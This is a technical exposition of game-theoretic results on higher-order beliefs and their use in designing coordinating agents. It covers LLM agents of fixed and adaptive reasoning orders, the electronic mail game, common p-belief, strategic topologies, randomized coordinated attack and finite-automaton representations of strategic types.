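Two agents of order 1 both stay with A, each waiting for the other to switch. Two agents of order 0 both switch to B, then both switch back, as do two agents of order 2 or one of each. With longer memory, this alternation eventually makes the counts of A and B nearly equal. The language model's choices then become more random, and the agents sometimes coordinate by luck. Two agents of order 1 never alternate, so they still score 0.

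Coordination in this game seems to depend only on whether one agent's order is odd and the other's even. An agent of order 3 would expect its partner to switch, so it would behave like an agent of order 1 and should coordinate with an agent of order 0, even though they are three orders apart. Mu and colleagues did not test this. In the joint-action game, by contrast, agents at every level above 0 choose the same action, so a mismatch between those levels does no harm.

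### Estimating the partner's order

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates partners of orders 0, 1 and 2 rather than assuming a fixed order for its partner. Each simulation predicts the real partner's next action. The agent selects one prediction, chooses the best reply to it, observes what the partner does, and records which simulations were wrong.

The agent selected a prediction using one of two rules. Follow-the-Leader uses the simulation with the fewest errors so far. Hedge selects a simulation at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Weights start at 1, and each error multiplies a simulation's weight by 1/e, about 0.37. For example, if orders 0 and 2 predict correctly in the first round and order 1 does not, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The agent can't tell whether its partner has order 0 or 2, but in the matrix game it doesn't need to, because its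 reply is the same for both.

When the partner's order is fixed, Follow-the-Leader scores 75 against orders 0 and 2, and 70 against order 1, which is equivalent to losing one round. Hedge scores between 70 and 73.3. The agent therefore performs almost as well as if it had known its partner's order from the start.

The choice of rule matters much more when two adaptive agents are paired. Two Follow-the-Leader agents score 0, while two Hedge agents score 68 with one-round memory and 64 with longer memory. The Follow-the-Leader agents apply the same deterministic rule to mirror-image histories, so they tend to revise their estimates together and stay mismatched. Hedge's random choices can break this symmetry. In the second navigation game, two Follow-the-Leader agents need 27.2 steps on average and two Hedge agents need 8.6. In Overcooked, the results are nearly the same, at 51.2 for Follow-the-Leader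 and 50.5 for Hedge.

Adapting helps less with partners that do not run on language models. Mu and colleagues paired different kinds of agents in Overcooked, including a greedy planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent averaged 48.1 steps with Follow-the-Leader and 49.2 with Hedge, compared with 56 to 64.6 for agents of fixed order. But the reinforcement-learning agent averaged 49.1, so adapting gave no clear advantage over it. The adaptive agent usually classified the planner and the reinforcement-learning agent as order 0.

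The benefits of matching orders also depend on the game. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the matrix game, so that whatever the partner chose, two of the three options would coordinate with it. They also raised the temperature to make the language model's choices more random. Mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs 47 to 74, while choosing at random would average 50. The matched pair of orders 1 and 2 scored only 46.5 with one-round memory, less than most mismatched pairs. The experiment changed both the number of options and the temperature, so it can't show how much each contributed.

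## When very high orders of belief change behaviour

Adding levels to a truncated model helps only if the extra orders of belief can change what an agent does. In some games the first two orders fully determine behaviour, while in others a doubt at order 20 reverses the prediction. A designer can tell these games apart by counting how many rounds of reasoning each one takes.

### One order of belief per round

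Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, define ICR as a recursion. Let t be a type with belief β(t) about the state and the partner's type, and let R₀(t) contain all of its actions. Then

Rₖ₊₁(t) = the actions that are a best reply to some forecast ν.

A forecast ν is a probability distribution over triples of a state, a partner type and a partner action. Summing ν over the partner's actions must give β(t). Also, ν may give positive probability to an action of partner type u only if that action is in Rₖ(u). The ICR actions are those that survive every round.

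In the earlier example with two logs, each right with probability 0.8, elimination takes two rounds. The first round rules out acting for a low type but not for a high type, because the high type's partner might still act on every live task. In the second round, the high type can no longer expect a low partner to act, so this round rules out acting for the high type too.

The word "correlated" means a forecast may link the partner's action to the state, even if the partner cannot observe the state. In one of Dekel and colleagues' examples, two states are equally likely. Player 1 can take a sure 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if player 2 chooses left in the first state or right in the second, and 0 otherwise. If player 2's choice is independent of the state, the gamble wins half the time, so player 1 should refuse it. But if player 1 suspects that player 2's choice depends on the state, player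 1 can be certain of winning the gamble. ICR allows this suspicion.

A stricter rule, interim independent rationalizability, forbids such suspicions, but its predictions can differ between types with the same belief hierarchy. In the example, Dekel and colleagues add signals that leave every order of belief about the state unchanged. With these signals, player 1 can expect to win the gamble with probability 2/3 without any forbidden suspicion, so the gamble survives the stricter rule too.

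ICR avoids this problem but rules out less behaviour. In another example, a player gives up 1 point to bet, and if both players bet, the state determines which one gives the other 3 points. A player who thinks their opponent bets only in the state where the opponent would lose those 3 points expects to gain half a point by betting. Under ICR, both players can therefore bet, although together they would always lose 2 points.

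Dekel and colleagues prove that round m of the recursion depends only on beliefs up to order m. In round 1, the partner might do anything, so only the agent's probabilities for the states matter. In round 2, the agent needs to know which actions the partner has left in each state. The partner's first-order belief determines those actions, so the agent's second-order belief is sufficient. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

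Modelling a game where elimination finishes after m rounds therefore takes only m orders of belief. If a single action remains after round m, every type with the same first m orders must choose that action, whatever it believes at higher orders. In the two-log example, any agent that shares the high type's first two orders of belief will wait. If several actions remain, beliefs above order m may still rule out some of them.

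### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which no fixed number of orders of belief is enough. Dekel and colleagues analyse a version with the joint-action game's payoffs.

Suppose the task is live with probability 0.9 and only A can see its status. If it is live, A's machine automatically sends B a message. B's machine confirms it, A's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability 0.1, and the exchange ends at the first loss. Each agent sees only how many messages its own machine has sent.

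When the exchange ends, an agent that has sent at least one message cannot tell whether its last message got lost or the message arrived and the partner's reply got lost. The first explanation has a relative probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives probabilities of about 0.53 for the first and 0.47 for the second.

Elimination first rules out acting for A when the task is cancelled, since acting would then lose 2 points. If B has received nothing, it assigns probability 0.53 to the task being cancelled, so acting is worth at most 0.47 − 2 × 0.53, or about −0.58, and B waits. If A has sent one message, it knows that the task is live but assigns probability 0.53 to B having received nothing and therefore waiting. Acting is again worth at most −0.58, so A waits. The same calculation applies to B after one message, then to A after two, and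 so on.

| Agent | Messages sent | Explanation with probability 0.53 | Matches common knowledge of "live" up to order | Acting drops out in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | Task cancelled | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | B has sent 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | A has sent 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A | 2 | B has sent 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A | 10 | B has sent 9 | 19 | 20 |

No number of confirmations makes acting rational. After A has sent ten messages, its beliefs up to order 19 are the same as if it were common knowledge that the task is live, yet round 20 of elimination rules out acting. A designer who kept only those 19 orders and assumed common knowledge above them would wrongly predict that the agents might act.

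A more reliable network doesn't help. If the network loses messages with probability α, an agent assigns probability (1 − α)/(2 − α) to its last message having arrived. This is always below 1/2, but an agent needs 2/3 to act.

The size of the penalty for acting alone does affect the result. If an agent lost 0.5 points instead of 2 for acting alone on a live task, then an agent that knew the task was live would need only a 1/3 probability that its partner acts. B would still wait after receiving nothing. But A, after sending one message, could assign a probability of 0.47 to B having received it and acting, which is above 1/3. Elimination would stop there, leaving both actions available to A once it has sent a message and to B once it has received one.

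### Hierarchies that force either action

In the e-mail game, a doubt at a high order rules out acting. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) prove a much more general result in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. For any type and any of its rationalizable actions, a modeller can make that action the only rationalizable one by changing the type's beliefs, and the changes can be as small as desired at every order up to any chosen one. The action then remains the only rationalizable one under any further change that is small enough.

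The theorem requires a rich set of possible payoffs. This richness condition is usually that, for every action, there is some state in which that action is strictly better than any other, whatever the partner does. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, writes that the condition essentially relaxes all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs.

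The joint-action game meets only half of this condition. When the task is cancelled, waiting is better whatever the partner does, but there is no state in which acting is better whatever the partner does. Both agents always waiting is an equilibrium, so waiting is rationalizable for every type. A high-order doubt can therefore rule out acting but not waiting.

Adding an "urgent" state, in which acting earns 1 point whatever the partner does, can rule out waiting too. Suppose the task is urgent with probability 0.6 and otherwise merely live. A sees which it is, and the machines exchange messages only if the task is merely live. The network now loses each message with probability 0.6, so an agent assigns 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.71, to its last message having been lost. A acts if the task is urgent. If B has received nothing, it assigns 0.71 to the task being urgent, so acting is worth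 at least 0.71 − 2 × 0.29, or about 0.14. A then acts after sending one message, because it assigns 0.71 to B having received nothing, in which case B acts. The argument continues up the chain as before.

After A has sent ten messages in either version, its beliefs up to order 19 match those it would have if it were common knowledge that the task is merely live. The first 19 orders therefore don't distinguish the two versions, but A must wait in the first and act in the second.

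Economists often narrow the rationalizable actions with a refinement, such as a rule for choosing among several equilibria. A designer might assume, for example, that A and B will act on a live task because both prefer that outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a refinement's prediction survives small errors in the specified beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the designer could have made it without the refinement.

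Penta objects that the richness condition is unnecessarily demanding in many settings, and studies what happens when some common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs remain. The objection applies to A and B if their designer knows that no task is worth doing alone and has built this knowledge into both. The urgent state is then irrelevant, but the original e-mail game still rules out acting.

### Partners that might not reason at all

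In a Harsanyi type space, players take for granted that the others reason without limit. Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, construct a larger universal type space without this assumption. It contains types whose beliefs stop at a finite order, including a naive type with no beliefs, and types for players who reason without limit but suspect that others do not. Mertens and Zamir's universal type space is the part of this larger space in which unlimited reasoning is common belief.

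Heifetz and Kets apply their space to global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced. In a global game, players have to coordinate after receiving slightly noisy signals about the payoffs. The standard result is that only one action is rationalizable, because elimination starts with players who receive extreme signals and spreads to the rest. Heifetz and Kets find that a small "grain of naiveté" is enough for both actions to survive. Players need only think that others think, and so on, that someone might have a finite depth of reasoning.

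A similar doubt can stop elimination in the original e-mail game. Suppose that A, after sending five messages, assigns probability 0.7 to B being naive. Elimination doesn't rule out acting for a naive B, so A can expect B to act and may act too. After sending five messages, B believes that A has sent either five or six. A might act in either case, so B might act as well, and the same reasoning applies further up the chain. After sending ten messages, A has no doubt about B's reasoning, and doubt appears only many orders up in A's beliefs about beliefs. Some hierarchies near common knowledge therefore leave both actions available, while others force one of them.

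People can realistically have this kind of doubt. In experiments where participants tried to guess a fraction of the average guess, some worked out what unlimited reasoning would imply but did not expect everyone else to do the same. Heifetz and Kets's theorem concerns global games, so it does not show how often such doubts would restore joint action in other games.

### Common p-belief

The e-mail game raises the question of what agents need instead of common knowledge. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet answered with common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least p, everyone assigns probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on at every order. They proved that if the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for some p close to 1, each equilibrium of the game with commonly known payoffs has a counterpart that is at least approximately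 an equilibrium in the game without common knowledge.

A designer can verify common p-belief without checking infinitely many orders. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it occurs, every agent assigns probability at least p to both the event itself and the fact of interest. In the two-log example with 90% accuracy, the event is that both logs read "live". An agent whose log reads "live" assigns probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to this event and 0.9 to the task being live. Whenever both logs read "live", it is therefore common 0.82-belief that the task is live.

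In the e-mail game, "live" is never common p-belief for any p above 0.47, no matter how many messages arrive. Agents whose beliefs match common knowledge up to a very high order can therefore be far from it in the sense that matters for their behaviour.

In the joint-action game, acting is rationalizable only if it is common 2/3-belief that the task is live. This is not always enough, because the agent needs both the task to be live and its partner to act. With 80% accurate logs, two "live" readings produce common 0.68-belief that the task is live, which is slightly above 2/3. But an agent whose log reads "live" assigns a probability of only 0.64 to both conditions holding, so it waits.

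Common 5/6-belief is always enough for acting. If an agent assigns at least p to each of two events, it assigns at least 2p − 1 to both occurring, and 2p − 1 is at least 2/3 when p is at least 5/6. With the 90% accurate logs, the level of common belief is 0.82, just short of 5/6, but acting is still possible because the high type assigns 0.81 to both conditions, which is more than 2/3.

This suggests fixing the e-mail game by turning off the confirmations. Suppose A's machine sends one message when the task is live, and B's machine doesn't confirm it. A assigns probability 0.9 to B having received the message. If B receives it, B is certain that the task is live and that A knows this. "Live" is then common 0.9-belief whenever the message arrives, and A's expected payoff from acting is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 if B acts on receiving it. Unlimited automatic confirmations would increase the order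 of the agents' knowledge, but they would also reduce the highest p for which "live" can be common p-belief from 0.9 to 0.47, making joint action impossible.

If the designer caps the exchange at N messages, acting is rationalizable again for the sender and the receiver of the last message. Both agents are in this position only if all N messages arrive, which happens with probability 0.9ᴺ when the task is live. With these payoffs, a cap of one message works best.

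### Critical types

Jeffrey Ely and Marcin Pęski used common p-belief to identify the hierarchies for which truncation is risky. They call a type critical if, in some game, its rationalizable behaviour stays different from that of other types whose beliefs get closer and closer to its own at every finite order. The e-mail game shows that a type with common knowledge of the task being live is critical.

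Ely and Pęski proved that a type is critical exactly when, for some p above 0, it has common p-belief in a closed set of hierarchies that leaves out at least one possible hierarchy. Every type in a finite type space meets this condition, because the agents there have common certainty that only finitely many hierarchies are possible. In a topological sense, most hierarchies are not critical, but the models that people can write down usually contain critical types.

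A critical type is not necessarily sensitive in the game a designer cares about. The two-log agents with 80% accuracy have critical types because their type space is finite. But in the joint-action game, no change to their beliefs above order 2 could make acting rationalizable. Because a finite model is always sensitive in some game, designers need to check the rounds of elimination in their own game.

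### Which finite models approximate behaviour

The product topology compares types by their beliefs. A sequence of types approaches a limit in this topology if its beliefs approach the limit's at every fixed order. The e-mail agents approach common knowledge in this sense as the number of messages grows. The strategic topology, which Dekel and colleagues introduce in *Topologies on types*, compares types by their behaviour.

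The strategic topology uses a relaxed version of ICR that keeps every action whose expected payoff comes within ε of a best reply. In a given game, the strategic distance between two types is the difference between the smallest values of ε at which a given action survives for each of them. In the e-mail game, the action of acting survives under common knowledge even when ε is 0, but it requires an ε of about 0.58 for an agent that has sent any finite number of messages. This gap does not shrink as the number of messages grows, so the e-mail agents do not approach common knowledge in the strategic topology.

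*Topologies on types* also proves that for every type there is a sequence of types from finite type spaces that approaches it strategically in every game. If payoffs are bounded, a finite model can therefore reproduce an agent's behaviour in a given game as closely as a designer wants. Matching only the first several orders of belief does not guarantee this.

The proof groups types by what they do, in four steps:

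1. Choose a finite list of games that approximates all games with at most m actions per player.
2. For each type, game and action, calculate the smallest ε for which the action survives, and round it up to a multiple of some small number.
3. Put types with the same list of rounded values into one group. There are only finitely many possible lists.
4. Copy the beliefs of one representative of each group, replacing each partner type with its group.

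Every action that is approximately rationalizable for the original type remains so for its group, but the group may gain new rationalizable actions. Suppose the list contained only the joint-action game. All of A's types that have sent at least one message would form one group, and all of B's types would form another. If each representative had sent five messages, both groups would be certain that the task is live and that the partner's group is certain of it too. They would have common certainty, so acting would become rationalizable again. Larger values of m add games to the list, including games that reward agents for reporting their beliefs accurately. These games separate types with different beliefs, so the extra rationalizable actions eventually disappear.

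The designer has to limit the number of actions before choosing the finite model, because finite models cannot approximate every type uniformly over all finite games. Dekel and colleagues made this claim, but part of their argument relied on a false proposition. *"Topologies on types": Correction* (Chen and Xiong, 2008) gives a counterexample to that proposition. It confirms the conclusion with a different argument, based on a type that no sequence of finite types approximates uniformly over all finite games.

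Adding a common prior restricts finite models further. Finite types with a common prior can approximate every hierarchy in the product topology, but not every hierarchy in the strategic topology. Dekel and colleagues show this with a trading game. If both players trade, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets −2 in state L, and the payoffs are reversed in state R. A player who offers to trade when the other refuses gets −2, and a player who refuses gets 0.

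Suppose player 1 is certain of L, player 2 is certain of R, and they have common certainty of this disagreement. Each can then expect to gain from trading. Suppose instead that they have a common prior and each is willing to accept an expected loss of up to 1/4. Player 1 will trade only if it assigns probability at least 7/12 to the state being L and player 2 being willing to trade. Player 2 likewise needs at least 7/12 for R and a willing player 1. Averaged over all willing types, these conditions require the common prior to give L and R each a probability of at least 7/12 when both players are willing, which is impossible. Types with a common prior therefore stay a fixed distance from types that disagree, however many orders of belief they match.

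The choice of topology also affects how common unique predictions are. In the product topology, types with a single rationalizable action form an open and dense set, so having several looks rare. In the strategic topology, whole regions of types have several rationalizable actions. *Uniform topologies on types* (2010) describes the strategic topology as a tight measure of robustness, since an analyst who allows any larger set of errors in higher-order beliefs will make some prediction that is not robust.

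### Randomized coordinated attack

The e-mail game assumes that agents choose best replies, but in distributed computing a designer can program agents to follow a protocol. In the coordinated attack problem, such agents must agree on an action within R rounds of communication when an adversary can block any of the messages. Each agent starts with an input of 0 or 1. If any input is 0, every agent must choose 0, and if all inputs are 1 and every message arrives, every agent must choose 1. No deterministic protocol can meet these two conditions and guarantee agreement.

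George Varghese and Nancy Lynch showed that agents can come close if they use random numbers that the adversary cannot see. In the first round of their protocol, one agent draws a secret key k from 1 to R. It includes the key in its messages, and the others pass it on. Each agent also tracks its information level, which starts at 0 and rises to n + 1 when the agent learns that every other agent has reached at least level n. At the end, an agent chooses 1 if it knows the key, knows that all inputs are 1 and has reached at least level k.

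The agents' levels never differ by more than one. If one agent has reached level 6 and another only level 5, they disagree only when the key is exactly 6. The adversary doesn't know the key, so whatever messages it blocks, the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R, or 10% with ten rounds.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that information levels correspond exactly to orders of knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows everyone's input, an agent at level 2 also knows that everyone knows the inputs, and so on. The protocol therefore makes the required order of knowledge random, so a single missing order usually has no effect.

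Varghese and Lynch had shown that no protocol can reduce the worst-case probability of disagreement below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise this lower bound to 1/R, which matches the protocol. Their argument uses the fact that an agent must behave identically in situations it cannot tell apart. With two agents, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose all inputs are 1 but no messages arrive. Neither agent can rule out that the other's input is 0, so each chooses 1 with probability 0.
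2. Let the first round's message reach B but not A. A notices no difference, so it still chooses 1 with probability 0. If the agents may disagree with probability at most ε, B can choose 1 with probability at most ε.
3. Let the message to A arrive as well. With all later messages blocked, B can't notice this, so its limit is still ε. Exchanging the agents' roles gives the same limit for A.
4. Each further round raises the limit by at most ε. After R rounds every message has arrived, and both agents must choose 1 with certainty. So R × ε must be at least 1.

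Lehnherr and Rajsbaum state the bound for every possible situation, but they prove it only for the adversary's most damaging choice. For example, the agents in Varghese and Lynch's protocol always agree when every message arrives.

The protocol does not solve the e-mail game for agents that choose their own actions. An agent whose level equals the key knows its partner may be one level lower and about to choose 0. If the agent considered this about as likely as not, the joint-action payoffs would lead it to wait. A designer would have to ensure that the agents follow the protocol even then.

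If the network guarantees that at least one message arrives in every round, the possible situations for two agents after R rounds form a chain of 3ᴿ situations, in which each looks the same as the next to one of the agents. The probability of choosing 1 can then rise in many more steps, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound falls to a constant divided by 3ᴿ. They do not give a protocol that reaches this bound. Varghese and Lynch's protocol still works but may no longer be optimal.

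## The smallest representation for a given game

The e-mail game shows that no fixed number of orders of belief is enough for every game. But a designer often knows which game the agents will play, and can then ignore any difference in belief that has no effect in that game. In the joint-action game, for example, B's beliefs matter to A only because they affect whether B acts.

Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, presents joint work with Olivier Gossner on how much information about beliefs a designer can discard. For any finite game, they replace each order of an agent's belief with the set of actions that survive the corresponding round of interim correlated rationalizability (ICR). The resulting sequences of action sets form the strategic type space, the smallest description of types that still determines every round of ICR. This space usually contains infinitely many types,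 but a finite automaton generates them all.

### From beliefs to surviving actions

In the joint-action game, every type starts with two actions, acting and waiting. Waiting is never eliminated, so types differ only in when, if ever, acting is eliminated. A single label is therefore enough to describe a type, either a round number or "never". In the e-mail game with 10% message loss, B has label 1 if it has received nothing, and A has label 20 after sending ten messages. If it is common knowledge that the task is live, both agents have the label "never".

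An agent's label depends only on the probabilities it assigns to the states and its partner's labels, not on the beliefs that gave the partner those labels. Let qₖ be the probability A assigns to the task being live and acting still being available to B after round k. Acting survives round k+1 for A if qₖ is at least 2/3. Suppose A is certain that the task is live, and assigns probability 0.1 to B having label 1, 0.3 to label 5 and 0.6 to "never". Then q₀ is 1, q₁ to q₄ are 0.9, and q₅ is 0.6, so acting drops out for A in round 6.

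An action that drops out never returns. If B has fewer actions left than in the previous round, every forecast A can still make of B's behaviour was already possible in that round, so any action that is a best reply to one of these forecasts was a best reply then too. Since both agents start with all their actions, their sets can only shrink or stay the same.

An agent with n actions can therefore lose actions in at most n − 1 different rounds. Ignoring timing, there are at most 13 sequences of sets for three actions and 75 for four. Each loss can come arbitrarily late, so there are usually infinitely many sequences when timing is included. This infinity is countable, whereas the universal type space contains a continuum of hierarchies.

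### Why every round is necessary

A strategic quotient is a system of labels for types that meets three requirements:

- Every type in every type space has a label.
- The probabilities an agent assigns to the states and its partner's labels determine its own label.
- An agent's label determines which of its actions survive each round of ICR.

The universal type space is a strategic quotient whose labels are complete belief hierarchies. Another, for the joint-action game, labels each type with the round in which acting is eliminated and the exact probability the type assigns to "live", which is more detail than necessary.

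The strategic type space is the smallest strategic quotient because the labels of any other strategic quotient determine the sequences of surviving actions, though the sequences may not determine the labels. Like the universal type space, it is unique up to relabelling.

A representation that keeps only the actions surviving every round can change the ICR predictions, as Gossner and Veiel (2026) show with a version of the e-mail game in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*. In the version described earlier, only waiting survives for every type, so a designer who keeps only the final sets would merge all of A's types into one, and all of B's. With no other information, each merged type assigns the prior probability of 0.9 to the task being live. Because this is above 2/3, acting survives for both agents when ICR is recomputed in the merged model. The original elimination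 started with a type of A that knew the task was cancelled, and the merged model has no such type.

Even the full sequence leaves out information that a designer may need. A Harsanyi type has one belief, but a strategic type represents a set of beliefs. For example, an agent that assigns probability 0.6 to "live" and an agent that assigns 0.1 both have label 1. By acting, the first would lose at least 0.2 points on average and the second at least 1.7, so the label doesn't show how much an agent would lose by making a mistake.

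The label alone is also not enough to update an agent's beliefs. Suppose both agents receive a signal that is four times as likely when the task is live. The first agent's probability rises to 0.86, so acting may now survive, while the second's rises only to 0.31. If agents will receive more evidence before they choose, the designer has to keep their probabilities and recompute the labels.

### An automaton with two nodes

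A finite automaton is a diagram with finitely many nodes joined by arrows. Here, each node is labeled with an action set, and following the arrows from a starting node produces a sequence of sets. The automaton for a game produces exactly the sequences that some type can have.

Suppose A and B each choose between two servers, north and south. The system either works normally or has a fault. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

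| | B chooses north | B chooses south |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, A chooses north | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, A chooses south | 0 | 1 |
| Fault, A chooses north | −1 | 0 |
| Fault, A chooses south | 0 | 1 |

For each agent, north scores 1 point more than south if the system is normal and the other agent chooses north, and 1 point less in every other case. South is therefore dominant when there is a fault, since it is better whatever the other agent does. North is a best reply only if the agent assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the system being normal and the other agent choosing north.

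In round 1, north drops out for any type that thinks a fault is more likely than not. In later rounds, it drops out for any type that assigns a probability below 1/2 to the event both that the system is normal and that its partner can still choose north. South always survives, because the partner might choose it.

The automaton has one node for "both servers" and one for "south only". From "both servers", an agent can stay or move to "south only", which it never leaves. Every path through the automaton is possible. For example, suppose type 0 is certain that there is a fault, type 1 is certain that the system is normal and its partner is type 0, type 2 is certain that the system is normal and its partner is type 1, and so on. North then drops out for type t in round t+1. If it is common knowledge that the system is normal, north never drops out.

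The joint-action game has the same automaton, with "both actions" and "wait only" as its nodes, even though its threshold is 2/3. The automaton shows which sequences can occur, but the payoffs are needed to determine which one a particular agent has. In the two-log example with 80% accuracy, an agent whose log reads "live" can assign a probability of at most 0.64 to the task being live and its partner acting. This is below 2/3, so acting is eliminated for this agent, but with a threshold of 1/2 it would survive every round.

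### An automaton that alternates

In the second example, the payoffs are the same when the system is normal. During a fault, each agent's payoff depends only on its own choice: A earns 1 point on south and 0 on north, while B earns 1 on north and 0 on south.

In round 1, A can be sure to prefer south only if it thinks a fault is more likely than not. Its partner might still choose either server, so no belief can leave A with only north. For the same reason, B can end round 1 with only north but not with only south.

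In round 2, some types of B have only north left. If A assigns probability above 1/2 to the system being normal and B being one of these types, A is left with only north. But round 1 left no type of B with only south, so A has no new reason to choose south, and a type of A that could not rule out north in round 1 still cannot in round 2. By round 3, some types of B have only south left, which gives A a new reason to choose south, and the pattern repeats.

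| Round | A can first be left with only | B can first be left with only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | North |
| 2 | North | South |
| 3 | South | North |
| 4 | North | South |

The automaton therefore needs two nodes for "both servers". From the first, an agent can move to "south only" or to the second. From the second, it can move to "north only" or back to the first. The two agents share this diagram, but A starts at the first node and B at the second.

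Every path is again possible. Suppose each agent's type 0 is certain that there is a fault and that its partner is also type 0. Every other type t is certain that the system is normal and assigns probability 2/3 to its partner being type t − 1 and 1/3 to type t + 1.

| Type | A is left with | B is left with | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | South | North | 1 |
| 1 | North | South | 2 |
| 2 | South | North | 3 |
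| 19 | North | South | 20 |
| 20 | South | North | 21 |

A's types 19 and 20 have identical beliefs up to order 19, but type 19 must choose north and type 20 must choose south. The automaton can represent both, because it only needs to track whether the number of rounds so far is odd or even.

### Why the automaton is always finite

Two histories of surviving actions lead to the same node if the same continuations can follow both. There are infinitely many histories, since an agent can keep an action for any number of rounds before losing it. The proof shows that they nevertheless have only finitely many different sets of continuations:

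1. A shrinking sequence stays constant for some rounds, changes, stays constant again, and so on. With n actions there are at most n constant stretches. If a set is the same at the start and end of a stretch, it cannot have changed in between. The sets at the first and last rounds of each stretch, together with the final set, therefore determine the whole sequence.
2. Take a list of selected rounds and consider all the combinations of surviving sets that types can have in those rounds. There are finitely many actions, so for a list of limited length there are only finitely many possible collections of combinations.
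3. Moving every selected round one round later changes the collection by a fixed rule, because each agent's new sets are its best replies to beliefs about the other agents' previous sets.
4. Repeatedly applying a fixed rule to finitely many possible collections must eventually produce a repetition. Waiting times therefore fall into finitely many classes, and any two waits in the same class have the same effect on what can happen next.
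5. The sets an agent has passed through and the class of each waiting time determine the possible continuations. There are finitely many such summaries, so finitely many nodes are enough.

In the first example, all waiting times have the same effect. In the second, the effect depends only on whether the waiting time is odd or even. Other games may have a longer initial phase or a longer cycle.

The proof does not give a practical way to compute the automaton from a payoff table. It uses the strategic type space itself to determine which final action sets are possible. A designer can work out the diagram by hand for small games like these, but does not yet have a general procedure for larger ones.

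### Comparison with universal types and frames

The universal type space keeps every difference in belief that could matter in some game. An agent that assigns 0.6 to "live" and one that assigns 0.1 have different universal types, because another game could include a bet that only the first would accept. A designer who doesn't know the game needs this detail, but in the joint-action game both agents wait.

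Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, simplify the universal type space differently, using frames. A frame divides each agent's types into finitely many groups. Two types must be in the same group if they assign the same probabilities to every combination of a state and a group of the partner's types.

The simplest frames use only first-order beliefs, such as whether an agent assigns probability at least 2/3 to "live". Others group types by whether "live" is common p-belief. The strategic frame of a game groups types that have the same final set of rationalizable actions. In the joint-action game, this gives two groups for each agent, one for types that might act and one for types that must wait. A designer can obtain this frame by merging the numbered labels of the strategic type space and keeping "never" separate. The frame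 can omit the timing needed to repeat the elimination because it classifies types whose full hierarchies are already available.

Chen and colleagues use frames to determine when a small error in a model of beliefs has only a small effect on behaviour. They prove that types approach a limit in the strategic topology exactly when they approach it on every frame, at a rate uniform across all orders of belief. Convergence in the product topology does not require a uniform rate.

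One of their examples modifies the e-mail game so that agents become certain that "live" is common knowledge after n messages. As n grows, an agent that has sent a fixed number of messages, say five, behaves more and more like its counterpart in the original game, whatever the payoffs. Yet the two agents' beliefs always differ substantially at some very high order. These differences don't matter, because a frame with finitely many groups can't put every number of messages in a separate group. In the joint-action game, agents below the threshold still wait, as they do in the original.

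To check a model for one known game, it is enough to check whether the approximating types converge at a uniform rate on that game's strategic frame. If they do, any action that is rationalizable in the limit eventually becomes at least approximately rationalizable for them. A model that fails this test may still make correct predictions. For example, if each agent's payoff depends only on the state and its own action, accurate first-order beliefs are enough, even when higher-order beliefs fail to converge.

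### Adding a common prior

The strategic type space does not assume a common prior, so a modeller can choose any suitable belief to represent each label. With a common prior, the belief attached to a label must be the average belief of all the types that share it. Gossner and Veiel show that this average may have different best replies from the individual beliefs.

Suppose A can choose actions a, b or c, and B can choose x, y or z. Action a gives A a payoff of 1, or 0 if B chooses z. Action b gives 1, or 0 if B chooses y. Action c always gives 2/3. If A is certain that B has only x and y left, a and b survive, because a always gives 1 and b does equally well if B chooses x. The same two actions survive if A is certain that B has only x and z left.

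Merging these two types with equal weight gives a type that assigns probability 1/2 to B having x and y left, and 1/2 to B having x and z left. This type can predict that B will choose y in the first case and z in the second. Actions a and b then each have an expected payoff of 1/2, so c becomes a best reply.

To prevent this, Gossner and Veiel tag the labels to separate beliefs whose average would have different best replies. An agent needs tags only for the first and last rounds of each constant stretch, so the number of labels stays countable. For each label, a designer must check at most twice as many best-reply conditions as the agent has actions. A designer who controls what the agents observe can therefore search over distributions of labels instead of all type spaces.

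Games with two actions per agent, including the joint-action game, need no tags. In these games, an action survives when an average payoff is above or below a threshold. If two types are on the same side of the threshold, so is their average.

Even for a fixed game, a finite type space cannot always reproduce the distribution of sequences exactly. The e-mail game, for example, has infinitely many sequences. But Gossner and Veiel prove that, for any model with a common prior, a finite model with a common prior can approximate the joint distribution of states and final action sets as closely as a designer wants. The approximation keeps each type's final set and the details of its first M rounds, and its error is at most the probability that elimination continues after round M. In their version of the e-mail game, with a 0.1 probability of the bad state, this probability is 0.9ᴹ, or about 0.5%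 for 50 rounds.

This is consistent with the earlier result that finite types with a common prior cannot approximate every hierarchy. That result covers behaviour across all games and includes hierarchies that violate the common prior. Here the game is fixed and the original model already has a common prior.

### What a designer needs to know in advance

To build the automaton, a designer needs a complete list of the states and of each agent's actions and payoffs. Agents from different developers may not share all of this information, and B's payoffs are probably the hardest for A's designer to find out.

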